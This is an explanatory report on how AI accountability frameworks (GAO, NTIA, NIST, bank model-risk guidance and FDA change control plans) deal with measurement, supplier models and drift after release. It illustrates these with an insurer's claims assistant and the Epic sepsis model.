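# AI risks that accountability frameworks do not handle: measurement, suppliers and change after release

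## What accountability frameworks require and what they assume

An accountability framework for artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of practices that assigns responsibility for an AI system and requires records, review and redress. Canada issued a directive on automated decisions in government in April 2019, and Singapore published the second edition of a model framework in January 2020. In June 2021 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published its own framework. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is a useful example because it pairs every practice with the evidence an auditor should collect. It is also still current, as GAO has since offered the same practices to the Department of Veterans Affairs, which now uses generative AI.

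Accountability frameworks specify who must account for a system and what that party must be able to produce. They help less when nobody can measure the risk well, when the system is built on a supplier's model, or when its behaviour changes after the organisation has approved it.

### The terms, and an insurer

Suppose an insurer uses an assistant bought from a software vendor to answer 100,000 questions a month about claims. Customers ask whether a burst pipe is covered, which form to send and how long they have to send it. The vendor wrote the assistant's instructions and connected it to the insurer's policy documents. To compose the answers, the assistant uses a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, which the vendor rents from a developer.

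*Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) distinguishes a model from a system. The report, written for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy, defines a model as a component that turns inputs into outputs by computational or statistical means. A system is the whole arrangement that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions for a set of objectives. The insurer's system therefore includes the rented model, the vendor's instructions, the policy documents and any rule for passing hard questions to staff.

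A developer builds a model or system and a deployer puts it to use. The insurer is a deployer. The vendor is both, since it deploys the developer's model and develops the assistant that the insurer buys. Goodman allows a firm to be both, and defines accountability as the process of holding organisations answerable for the risks and harms of the AI systems they develop or deploy, a definition that covers all three firms.

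*Framing Risk* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, adopts a definition of risk that combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. Risk management is the coordinated work of directing an organisation with regard to risk. Some invented figures show why both probability and consequences matter. If one answer in 100 names the wrong form, and each mistake costs $40 to correct, the insurer's assistant makes 1,000 such mistakes a month, at a cost of $40,000. If one answer in 10,000 wrongly tells a customer that a loss is not covered, and the customer gives up a valid claim worth $20,000, ten such mistakes a month cost $200,000. The rarer error carries five times the risk, and its cost falls on customers who may never find out, so it may not appear in the insurer's complaints or accounts.

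GAO divides the life cycle of an AI system into design, development, deployment and continuous monitoring. Over these four phases, an organisation defines the system's purpose, gathers data, builds and validates one or more models, deploys the system and keeps assessing its effects. The phases repeat and overlap, and the organisation can decide to retire the system at any point in its operation. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review of how federal agencies buy AI, uses the same four phases. In the insurer's case, three life cycles run at once, for the developer's model, the vendor's assistant and the insurer's service, and the insurer manages only the last.

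### The GAO framework

GAO assembled its framework from 34 interviews, 68 publications and a two-day forum in September 2020 with experts from government, industry, universities and non-profit groups. A practice qualified if at least two independent sources described it as important. The framework has 31 practices under four headings: governance, data, performance and monitoring. The audit procedure is much the same for every practice. The auditor collects documents, reviews them against a set of questions and interviews the people who wrote or follow them. GAO wrote the framework mainly for federal agencies but also addressed it to industry, so the insurer could adopt it now.

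Governance covers goals, staff, legal compliance and risk planning. It includes defining roles, responsibilities and the delegation of authority, so that somebody can correct the system in time. An auditor would ask for organisation charts, the charters of governance boards and the policies that delegate authority, then interview managers to check whether they understand their roles. One forum participant suggested also collecting the minutes of meetings, to check that the people on the chart meet. This is a useful addition, because a chart can show roles that nobody has filled. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* audit of October 2026, on responsible use in the Defense Department, found that the department's guidance assigned roles but that the office in charge had trouble with collaboration and with its workforce. By February 2026 that office had filled three of its ten authorised positions,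 according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

The data practices cover both the data used to train a model and the data the system uses in operation. Organisations should, for example, assess the reliability of the data behind their models. The auditor wants these assessments, records of where the data came from, a list of corrections, and samples of the training data for independent statistical analysis. The insurer could supply most of this for its policy documents and past claims letters, but none of it for the text used to train the language model.

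On performance, GAO calls for metrics that are "precise, consistent, and reproducible" for each component and for the whole system. The auditor examines the performance management plan and the system's specifications, and asks who chose each metric, why, and whether it fits the system's goals. For the insurer, a reasonable metric might be the share of answers to a fixed set of past questions that experienced claims handlers judge consistent with the policy wording.

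GAO deals with change through monitoring. It distinguishes data drift, in which the statistical properties of incoming data diverge from those of the training data, from model drift, in which the relation between inputs and predictions changes. An organisation should decide in advance how much of either it will accept, and may need to retrain a component that goes outside that range. The auditor asks for the monitoring plan, documents explaining how the organisation chose the range, and the statistical tests that would detect a breach. A related practice calls for change logs that cover corrective actions and versions of the system. How often to check a model depends on its use. A model that recognises objects in photographs can go longer between checks than one that detects phishing, because phishers change their tactics, while objects mostly look the same over time.

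An insurer that worked through the whole list would have an executive responsible for the assistant, a written statement of its purpose, test results on file, a monitoring schedule and a log of corrections. If the assistant misled a customer, an investigator would know whom to question and what to read.

### The NTIA report

GAO wrote for auditors already conducting an audit, while NTIA asked what government should do to ensure that audits happen and have consequences. After a public request that drew more than 1,400 comments, Goodman described accountability as a chain in which documentation, disclosure and access make independent evaluation possible, and evaluation gives regulators, courts and customers grounds to act. On this view, disclosure alone does not hold anyone to account. An insurer that published its error rate would be no more accountable unless a regulator, a claimant's lawyer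 or a customer comparing policies could act on it.

The report ends with eight recommendations to the federal government, including guidelines for auditors, mandatory independent evaluation of high-risk systems, and a requirement that government suppliers adopt sound AI practices. NTIA also paid more attention than GAO to how information passes between companies. It wanted developers to tell deployers what a model is for, and deployers to report back on how they modified it and what effects it had. The report's account of how the parts of accountability fit together has held up better than its recommendations, several of which built on Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, and the White House budget office then issued two new memoranda on the use and purchase of AI, as GAO records.

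### Four assumptions

Both documents depend on four conditions that may not hold: someone can measure the risk, the accountable party can see and control what it answers for, the system in use is the one the assessors examined, and there is an agreed standard to compare it with. GAO's staff and the experts they consulted knew about much of this, and the 2021 text warns about each point. It mostly lacks a method for dealing with these problems and a way for a buyer to get the information that a method would need.

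A metric can be precise and reproducible and still measure the wrong thing. GAO gives the example of a model that American health care managers used to find patients who needed extra help. Its developers measured need by past spending on care. Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan showed in 2019 that Black patients tended to have lower spending at the same level of need, so the model gave them lower risk scores than their health warranted. Spending is easy to count, so an auditor who checked only whether the metric was reproducible would have passed it.

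The insurer would also struggle to find rare errors by sampling. Suppose its claims handlers check 500 of the assistant's answers each month. If one answer in 10,000 wrongly denies cover, a sample of 500 contains on average 0.05 such answers, and in about 19 months out of 20 the handlers will find none. Most of their reports would show no wrongful denials, even while the system cost customers $200,000 a month. The handlers also need to know the right answer in every case they check, which may take a lawyer if a policy clause is disputed. One of GAO's forum participants warned that existing tests might not give enough confidence to support strong requirements, in which case an organisation could rely less on the system, supervise it closely or rebuild it to make testing easier. This is sound advice, but the organisation must still judge how much confidence is enough. NTIA called for more research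 into common evaluation methods, and NIST listed the difficulties of measurement at length in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework.

GAO told organisations that buy AI to write into their contracts a right of access to data, models and parameters (the numerical values that a model acquires in training), sufficient for oversight and audit. Participants in its forum explained that vendors resist because source code and methods are trade secrets that a rival might reverse-engineer, and because training data may hold private material such as medical records. The Canadian government addresses part of this problem by keeping a right to test proprietary components when an audit or investigation requires it. A private insurer has less bargaining power than a national government, and its contract is with the vendor, which cannot pass on rights over the model that it never obtained from the developer.

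Experience has not yet filled the gap either, at least in the US government. GAO's 2026 review looked closely at 13 AI purchases by four agencies, some of which bought AI as a continuing service, with the vendor supplying the capability and its outputs over time. GAO found that the four agencies were not yet systematically collecting lessons from their purchases, including lessons about contract terms on data rights or testing. Even full access would not completely solve the problem, because, as participants in the 2020 forum noted, most AI systems are hard to analyze directly even when the examiner has the software, the data and the trained network. The insurer might therefore get every contract term it asks for and still be unable to explain why the assistant told a particular customer that her roof was not covered.

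GAO's framework addresses change after approval by including monitoring as one of its four principles. US bank supervisors had similarly expected lenders to keep checking their models since 2011. However, when GAO asked ten parts of the Defense Department about one AI use each, three respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

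A deeper problem is that GAO's remedies suit an organisation that runs its own model. Only whoever holds a component can retrain it when it drifts, and a change log is complete only if the people who keep it know about every change. Suppose the developer adjusts its model to make it more concise, and the assistant stops mentioning an exception to the flood exclusion. Neither the insurer nor the vendor has changed anything, so their logs are accurate but don't include the developer's adjustment. The approval on file covers the assistant as it was before the adjustment. A monthly sample might reveal the difference some weeks later, if it happened to include questions about floods.

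GAO tells auditors to determine whether an AI system is more effective, efficient and equitable than the conventional way of doing the same job. It also states that its framework does not set exact evaluation criteria or an acceptable level of performance, since many of these depend on the use. The omission is defensible because no single error rate could suit both a claims assistant and a weapon, but it leaves the organisation to make the hardest judgement, which is how well the system must perform.

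The insurer would naturally compare the assistant with its own staff. Supervisors might believe that staff get two answers in 100 wrong, while the vendor's tests put the assistant at one in 100. These figures measure different things, because the supervisors counted complaints and the vendor used questions it had prepared itself. The errors may also differ in kind, if an unsure employee asks a colleague but the assistant simply answers. Even a fair comparison would not show how much error to accept. GAO asks whether the organisation has defined its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is ready to bear for its objectives, but does not say how much that should be. The insurer could follow all 31 practices and still have no basis for deciding whether ten wrongly abandoned claims a month are too many.

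## 2011 to 2021: bank and hospital models that failed after approval

Banks were using statistical models to approve loans, value securities and set capital reserves long before most organisations had a policy on AI. Many of those models performed poorly in the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. Analysts had fitted models of mortgage default to data from years of rising house prices, and the models underestimated losses once prices fell. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on managing the risk of relying on models, known by its Federal Reserve reference number, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it.

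### The 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a method that turns input data, which may include expert judgement, into quantitative estimates. A model creates risk if it contains errors or if a bank uses it for something it does not suit. For example, a sound model of default among salaried borrowers becomes a risk when the bank applies it to self-employed borrowers.

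The regulators wanted each model validated by people with no stake in it and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. Validation starts with a conceptual review, in which the validators examine the model's theory, its assumptions, its choice of variables and the data its developers used. They also change the inputs slightly to see whether the output moves more than it should. For a loan model, they might ask whether past borrowers resemble the bank's present customers, and how the estimates change if interest rates rise by one point.

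Ongoing monitoring begins when the bank starts using the model. Staff check the data feeds and the code, log every change and compare the results with those of another model. They also track overrides, cases where an employee rejects the model's output. If overrides are frequent, or regularly turn out better than the model's output, the model probably needs rebuilding.

The bank must also compare predictions with outcomes. In back-testing, it makes this comparison over a period that the developers did not use to build the model. Suppose a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 loans will default within a year. If defaults are independent, the number should fall between about 173 and 227 in 19 years out of 20. If 260 loans defaulted, the bank would look for a factor that the model leaves out. In a recession defaults are not independent, so the real range is wider. When outcomes fall consistently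 outside the acceptable range, the bank should redevelop the model and test the old and new versions side by side against real outcomes before switching.

The regulators expected banks to review each model at least once a year and to validate any material change. They applied the same principles to models bought from vendors. The vendor should supply evidence of how it developed and tested the product, state the product's limitations, and keep monitoring it. If the vendor will not show its code, the bank can rely more on varying the inputs and comparing the model with others. The bank should also check the product against its own customers' outcomes and have a plan in case the vendor goes out of business. This advice is workable for a credit score, because a bank can change an applicant's income, see how the score moves, and find out later who repaid.

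The approach assumes that a model has a defined output, that the output can eventually be compared with a real outcome, and that the model does not change between checks unless somebody decides to change it. An annual review makes little sense otherwise. The insurer's claims assistant writes paragraphs, so it falls outside the 2011 definition of a model. The regulators noted that more qualitative approaches also need rigorous controls, but left them out of the guidance. They also did not foresee that suppliers of general-purpose models would change a product while a customer was using it.

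### Three ways for the world to move

A model can go wrong even if nobody changes it, because the world it describes can change. Statisticians write *x* for the model's inputs, such as a patient's age, temperature and blood tests, and *y* for the outcome it predicts, such as whether the patient develops an infection. P(x) is the distribution of the inputs, P(y) is how common the outcome is, and P(y|x) is the probability of the outcome given the inputs. A predictive model estimates P(y|x) from past data.

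If a hospital opens a maternity ward, its patients become younger and P(x) changes, which corresponds to GAO's data drift. The model's estimates may still be right for each patient, although they can be unreliable for kinds of patient that were rare in its training data. If a new virus causes fever and fast breathing, the probability that a patient with those symptoms has a bacterial infection changes. P(y|x) is then different, so the relation the model learned is wrong. This roughly corresponds to GAO's model drift.

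The overall rate of an illness, P(y), is the average over all patients of P(y|x), the probability of illness given a patient's characteristics. If the illness becomes rarer, either the mix of patients, P(x), or P(y|x) must have changed. A hospital can detect a change in P(x) immediately from its incoming data, but it has to wait for outcomes to detect a change in P(y) or P(y|x).

A change in P(y) can spoil an alert that still works exactly as designed. Take an alert with a sensitivity of 80%, so that it catches 80 of every 100 ill patients, and a specificity of 90%, so that it stays silent for 90 of every 100 who are well. The share of its alarms that are right also depends on *p*, the share of patients who are ill:

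share right = (0.8 × p) / (0.8 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p))

| Among 1,000 patients | 10% ill | 2% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 80 | 16 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 47% | 14% |

Nurses who were used to about one false alarm for each correct one now get six. Total alarms have dropped from 170 to 114, so a manager who only counted alarms might think the alert had improved. The same thing can happen immediately if a hospital tests an alert in intensive care and then installs it on general wards, where fewer patients are ill.

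### Outcomes that arrive late, or never

Comparing predictions with outcomes requires ground truth, meaning the real results. A borrower can take years to default on a mortgage. For models with long horizons, the Federal Reserve and OCC suggested using early-warning measures soon after launch, but only to supplement the full comparison. For mortgages, these measures could include missed payments. Some outcomes are never known, such as whether an applicant the bank turned down would have repaid.

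A useful alert can also appear less accurate than it is because staff act on it. Suppose the alert in the example warns of an illness that prompt treatment can prevent, in a hospital where 100 of 1,000 patients would otherwise develop it. Staff treat everyone with an alarm and prevent the illness in half of the 80 patients whom the alert correctly identified. The records now show 60 ill patients instead of 100. Only 40 of the 170 alarms came before an illness, so the alert appears to be right 23.5% of the time instead of 47%, and its sensitivity appears to have fallen from 80% to 67%. A hospital that followed the 2011 rule and rebuilt any model whose outcomes left the expected range might scrap an alert that was preventing illness.

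Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* and proposed a correction. They estimate how far the alert has lowered the illness rate, divide that by the share of patients with an alarm, and add the result to the observed share of correct alarms. In the example, the illness rate fell from 10% to 6%. Dividing those 4 points by 0.17 gives 23.5 points, which brings the share of correct alarms back to 47%. In their own simulations, when the alert raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the uncorrected share of correct alarms by about 65%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values.

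The 10% is hard to determine because, once the alert is running, nobody sees what would have happened without it. The hospital has to work backwards from the effect of the treatment, assuming that it has accounted for everything that influences both who receives treatment and who falls ill. It cannot test that assumption. A hospital could instead hide the alert for a random group of patients and measure its accuracy on them, but doctors who have come to rely on the alert may reasonably think that this puts those patients at risk. The correction also works only for yes-or-no outcomes with a single prediction per patient or hospital stay, so it cannot be used for a score that updates every few minutes.

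### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages organs and can kill. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies software to 56% of American hospitals and health systems, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers published what they described as the first independent validation of the model.

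*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The researchers used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the model's score separated patients with sepsis from the others. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

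At the threshold Michigan used, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. About 12% of its alerts were right. Doctors were already finding many of the patients it identified. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all cases.

Epic replied that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. It argued that Michigan's low threshold suited a rapid response team that wanted to flag more possible cases, and that a higher one would have produced fewer false alarms for doctors and nurses on the wards. Epic also denied that the model was secret, saying that administrators at customer hospitals could see its formula and inputs.

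The objection about the threshold is weak, because a higher threshold would have missed even more than 67% of cases, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. The objection about tuning is stronger, because a model fitted to one hospital's patients may well work badly on another's. But if the model needs tuning, a hospital could not rely on the company's published accuracy until it had done that work itself.

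Much of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, only that its definition was not the one that mattered to patients. A model trained this way learns to recognise sepsis that doctors have already recognised. The university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) supports this explanation. It reports that when researchers used only data from before patients received treatment or tests, the model did no better than a coin toss.

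Drift isn't needed to explain these results, because the model may have been just as poor on the day Michigan installed it. Drift came with the pandemic. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients generating an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the first case to 21% three weeks after. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations and had 35% fewer patients, yet daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

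P(x) had changed, since the patients who remained were sicker. It is unclear whether P(y|x) also changed, because the researchers counted alerts and did not measure accuracy. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct. But even a correct sepsis alert could mislead if it triggered a routine designed for bacterial infections in a patient with a virus. The nurses' complaints brought a faster response than any annual review could have, but they could not show whether the model had become less accurate or was only issuing more alerts.

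Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated this version across 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The old model kept running in the background, which allowed the side-by-side comparison that the bank regulators had recommended. The new version did better in all four systems, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. This gives some support to Epic's point about tuning, but the new version also uses a different statistical method, and the study did not test it untuned.

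Results still varied widely between hospitals. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. The model had its highest AUC at MetroHealth in Cleveland, but only 20% of the patients it flagged there had sepsis. At Oregon Health & Science University, the AUC was lower but sepsis was more than three times as common, and 26% of flagged patients had it. As in the worked example, accuracy depended on how common the condition was, so the vendor could not have given one accuracy figure that was right for all four hospitals.

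The study counts patients as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered both cultures and antibiotics. An alert that prompts those orders can therefore help make its own prediction count as correct, which makes the model look better than it is, while an alert that prevents illness makes the model look worse. The researchers found that recorded sepsis rates held steady after the switch. That is reassuring about the new version, but the old one had already been prompting doctors for years. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version as of August 2025.

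### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

Retraining is the obvious remedy for a drifting model, but it can require another regulatory review if the software counts as a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new submission when a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that wanted to update its model every few months would have to keep submitting updates for review, or leave the model unchanged while its accuracy declined.

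FDA proposed a way round this in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a manufacturer can describe planned changes when it first applies to sell the device. If FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

For a program that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans, the plan must contain a description of modifications. There the company might state that it will retrain the program once a year on new scans, and whether every hospital will get the same update. The plan must also contain a modification protocol covering how the company will gather data, retrain and test the program, and tell users about the update. The protocol sets the pass mark in advance, for instance a sensitivity of at least 92% on scans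 from hospitals that supplied no training data. Finally, the plan needs an impact assessment, in which the company weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. Retraining might raise average accuracy while making the program worse for older patients, so the company would commit to testing that group separately.

Changes FDA considers suitable include retraining to improve measured performance and accepting the same kind of data from a new source, such as another manufacturer's scanner. A company may also be able to add a limited new input, such as the patient's age, or tailor the device to a subgroup of the patients FDA originally authorised it for. FDA advises companies to keep the list of changes short and include only those they can test.

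A company cannot use a plan to change what the device is for. It could not turn the stroke program into a tumour detector, and generally could not extend it to a new group of patients. If the retrained version reached a sensitivity of only 91%, the company could not release it under the plan. Departing from a plan can make a device illegal to sell, and changing the plan usually requires a new submission. FDA is willing to consider models that update automatically, but encourages companies to limit how far the updates can go.

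Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has been through the process. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update that had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. The developers ensured that no patient's data appeared in more than one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the new version was no worse than the old one for subgroups of patients.

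These plans address one difficulty with accountability frameworks quite well. Even if the version in use is no longer the one FDA examined, FDA has examined the method that produced it and the test it had to pass. This only works if the manufacturer can foresee the change and obtain ground truth to test it. In April 2020 a plan could have allowed a company to retrain an alert on COVID-19 patients, but too few of them would have had known outcomes in the first few weeks. The plans also do not cover a hospital's decision to use a device on different wards, or the health software that federal law excludes from the definition of a device.

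The final guidance, which FDA reissued in August 2025, covers all three main routes by which AI-enabled devices reach the market. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* also lists final guidance on such plans for medical devices generally. The European Union's AI Act similarly exempts changes that a provider defines in advance, but it does not specify how detailed the definition must be, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out.

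Few manufacturers have used predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) so far. Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis found that of 794 AI-enabled devices FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to Eglovitch (2026), *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Only 72% of those plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. The researchers worked from FDA's databases, so some of the missing elements may exist in non-public documents. Many of the devices also predate the final guidance, and uptake may grow. The researchers suspect there are barriers to uptake that nobody has yet identified.

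A plan for changing a model is also of limited use if the company does not know when the model needs changing. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, a review article, cites a finding by Dolin and colleagues that only about 9% of the healthcare AI models authorised by the FDA came with plans for surveillance after deployment.

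## 2021 to 2023: NIST lists the difficulties and builds a framework around them

Bank supervisors and FDA wrote rules for the models in their own fields, but Congress used the defence authorisation act for 2021 to direct NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI in general. NIST asked for public comments in July 2021, held a workshop that October, and published a concept paper in December and a first draft in March 2022, according to the law firm Wiley's *NIST Seeks Feedback on Draft AI Risk Management Framework*.

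NIST released a second draft in August 2022. According to FedScoop's *NIST releases expanded artificial intelligence risk management framework draft*, it explained how the risks of AI differ from those of ordinary software. In its *Comment to NIST on the AI Risk Management Framework*, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University welcomed other changes in the draft, which defined risk, drew attention to the difficulties of managing it, and put governance ahead of the other functions. Dozens of organisations and individuals sent comments. NIST's *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* lists Google, Microsoft, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Property Casualty Insurance Association among them.

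NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, released on 26 January 2023, begins by explaining why AI risks are hard to manage, then turns to what organisations should do about them.

### Seven problems of measurement

NIST warns that an organisation's inability to measure a risk does not mean that the risk is either high or low. It then describes seven problems, several of which arise because different companies build and use a system. A developer may measure risk differently from its customers, or may not disclose its method. The developer of the insurer's language model might test it for dangerous advice about chemicals, while the insurer needs to know whether it interprets flood exclusions correctly. Results also depend on when in the system's life cycle the risk is measured, since a risk can go unnoticed during development and grow as the system adapts. A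 deployer may not realise that its own use of the system creates risks the developer never considered.

Experts have not agreed on robust and verifiable metrics. People can oversimplify a metric, game it, or come to rely on it in unexpected ways. Suppose the insurer pays its vendor for each question the assistant resolves, and the vendor counts a question as resolved when the customer stops typing. A customer who gives up a valid claim then counts as a success. An average can also hide harm to one group, such as customers writing in a second language, and the person harmed may not be a user. A tenant could lose out because of an answer the assistant gave to the landlord.

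NIST offers less on emergent risks, advising organisations only to identify them, track them and consider ways of measuring them. It also cautions that laboratory results may differ from results in use. For example, the vendor's test questions are probably complete sentences about one problem at a time, while a customer with water coming through the ceiling may write in fragments or raise several problems at once.

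Inscrutability can come from the model, poor documentation, or inherent uncertainty in the system. A better contract would help mainly with the documentation. Finally, an organisation that uses AI to assist or replace people needs a human baseline, meaning a measure of human performance to compare it with. NIST considers such baselines hard to set systematically because AI systems carry out different tasks from people and perform them differently.

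### Tolerance, priorities and the rest of the organisation

NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance, because the acceptable level of risk depends on the use and changes over time. It tells organisations to follow their sector's rules where these exist and otherwise to define a reasonable tolerance themselves. NIST intends its framework to suit every sector, but it concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where people have not resolved how to set a tolerance.

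NIST argues that trying to eliminate every risk wastes scarce resources, so organisations should concentrate on the systems with the highest risks. Systems that affect people or learn from sensitive personal data may need more initial attention. If severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, organisations should stop developing and using the system until they can manage the risk. NIST also wants providers to document residual risk, the risk left after controls, because it falls on users and other affected people.

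This ranking depends on measurements that NIST describes as unreliable. A manager at the insurer who ranked errors by recorded cost would spend the budget on wrong forms and overlook the costlier wrongful denials, which may not appear in the records.

NIST also says organisations should manage AI risks alongside cybersecurity, privacy and their other major risks. This requires commitment from senior managers and perhaps a change of culture, and NIST acknowledges that adopting its framework will not produce either or supply the right incentives. Small organisations may face different challenges from large ones.

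### What is specific to AI

In Appendix B of the framework, NIST lists 14 risks that are new or greater in AI than in ordinary software. A tester can check a program that calculates insurance premiums by working out the right premium from its formula, but the assistant has no such formula. The data behind an AI system may not represent the setting in which people use it, and ground truth may be unavailable or may not exist. Changes during training, even unintentional ones, can fundamentally alter how the system performs. Drift can require more frequent maintenance, and testers may struggle to decide what to test. NIST judged that practitioners could document AI to the standard expected of conventional engineering only in the simplest cases.

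Both kinds of software share other risks, including the privacy of underlying data, the energy used by heavy computing, and the security of the system and its hardware. Privacy and energy are also among the 14, so for those two the difference is one of degree.

Other software also makes companies dependent on suppliers, and the insurer presumably buys its payroll software too. But NIST found that earlier guidance could not deal with models that developers train in one domain and then adapt for another, or that customers use for purposes outside the original design. It found similar gaps on harmful bias, generative AI and attacks aimed at machine learning. The insurer's security team can therefore protect the assistant's data with familiar methods, but somebody has to find new methods for checking its answers.

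### Govern, Map, Measure and Manage

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sets out 72 outcomes, each a short statement of something an organisation should have in place or have done. They fall under four functions:

- Govern covers policies, responsibilities, training and culture, and supports the other three functions.
- Map establishes what the system is for, whom it may affect and which components it contains. An organisation should then know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead.
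- Measure covers testing, both before deployment and regularly during use.
- Manage covers how the organisation allocates resources to the risks it has found, responds to incidents and, if necessary, switches the system off.

Most users would begin with Govern and then Map, but they can take the functions in any order and choose only some of the outcomes. A companion website, the Playbook, suggests actions for each outcome. Organisations can use as many or as few of these suggestions as they like, and NIST says the Playbook is not a checklist or a complete set of steps.

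NIST lists the difficulties and the outcomes in separate parts of the framework. Going by their wording, they match up roughly as follows.

| Difficulty | Outcomes that address it |
|---|---|
| Third parties | Govern 6: policies on suppliers' software and data, with contingency plans for failures. Manage 3: regular monitoring of suppliers' resources and pre-trained models |
| Emergent risks | Measure 3.1: staff and procedures to identify and track unanticipated risks. Manage 2.3: procedures for responding to a previously unknown risk |
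| Lack of reliable metrics | Measure 1.1: a record of the risks that the organisation will not or cannot measure. Measure 3.2: consideration of ways to track risks that lack metrics |
| Life-cycle stage | Measure 2.4: monitoring of the system and its components in production. Manage 4.1: a post-deployment plan that includes appeals, incident response and change management |
| Real-world settings | Measure 2.3: evidence of performance in conditions similar to those of actual use. Measure 3.3: ways for users and affected communities to report problems |
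| Inscrutability | Map 2.2: a record of the limits of the system's knowledge. Measure 2.9: explanation and validation of the model |
| Human baseline | Map 3: comparison of capabilities, benefits and costs with appropriate benchmarks. Manage 2.1: consideration of alternatives that do not use AI |
| Risk tolerance | Map 1.5: a documented tolerance. Measure 2.6: evidence that residual risk is within it. Manage 2.4: a way to deactivate a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use |
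| Prioritisation | Manage 1.2: ranking by impact, likelihood and available resources. Manage 1.4: a record of residual risks |
| Integration | Govern 2: clear roles and lines of communication, with executives responsible for decisions about AI risk |

### Three outcomes at the insurer

Under Measure 1.1, organisations start with their most significant risks and document any that they will not or cannot measure. The insurer's handlers check 500 answers a month. If six answers in every 1,000 were wrongful denials, a sample of 500 would contain none in about one month out of 20. After a month with no errors in the sample, the insurer can be reasonably confident only that the assistant makes fewer than 600 wrongful denials a month. A board would understand the value of the handlers' checks better from this figure than from a report of "no errors found".

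NIST's *Measure*, the Playbook's chapter on this function, recommends looking beyond averages to clusters of failures that could be damaging. Suppose 5,000 of the month's 100,000 answers tell a customer that a loss is not covered, and these include all ten wrongful denials in the running example. If the handlers drew their 500 answers only from this group, the sample would contain one wrongful denial on average, and they would find at least one in about two months out of three. The same amount of work usually found none before.

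For Measure 2.4, which covers monitoring systems in production, NIST suggests setting control limits and having staff investigate when a measurement falls outside them. Suppose the assistant normally passes 8% of questions to staff. On days with 3,300 questions, chance alone would take the share outside 6.6% to 9.4% only about once a year. If it suddenly dropped to 5%, the assistant might have begun answering questions that it used to pass on, perhaps because the developer had changed the model. A storm could also move the share by changing what customers ask about. This check is cheap and fast, but because it does not use the right answers, it cannot show whether the assistant's answers have become worse. NIST also suggests assessing outputs against ground truth as it becomes available, which may never happen if a customer never files a claim.

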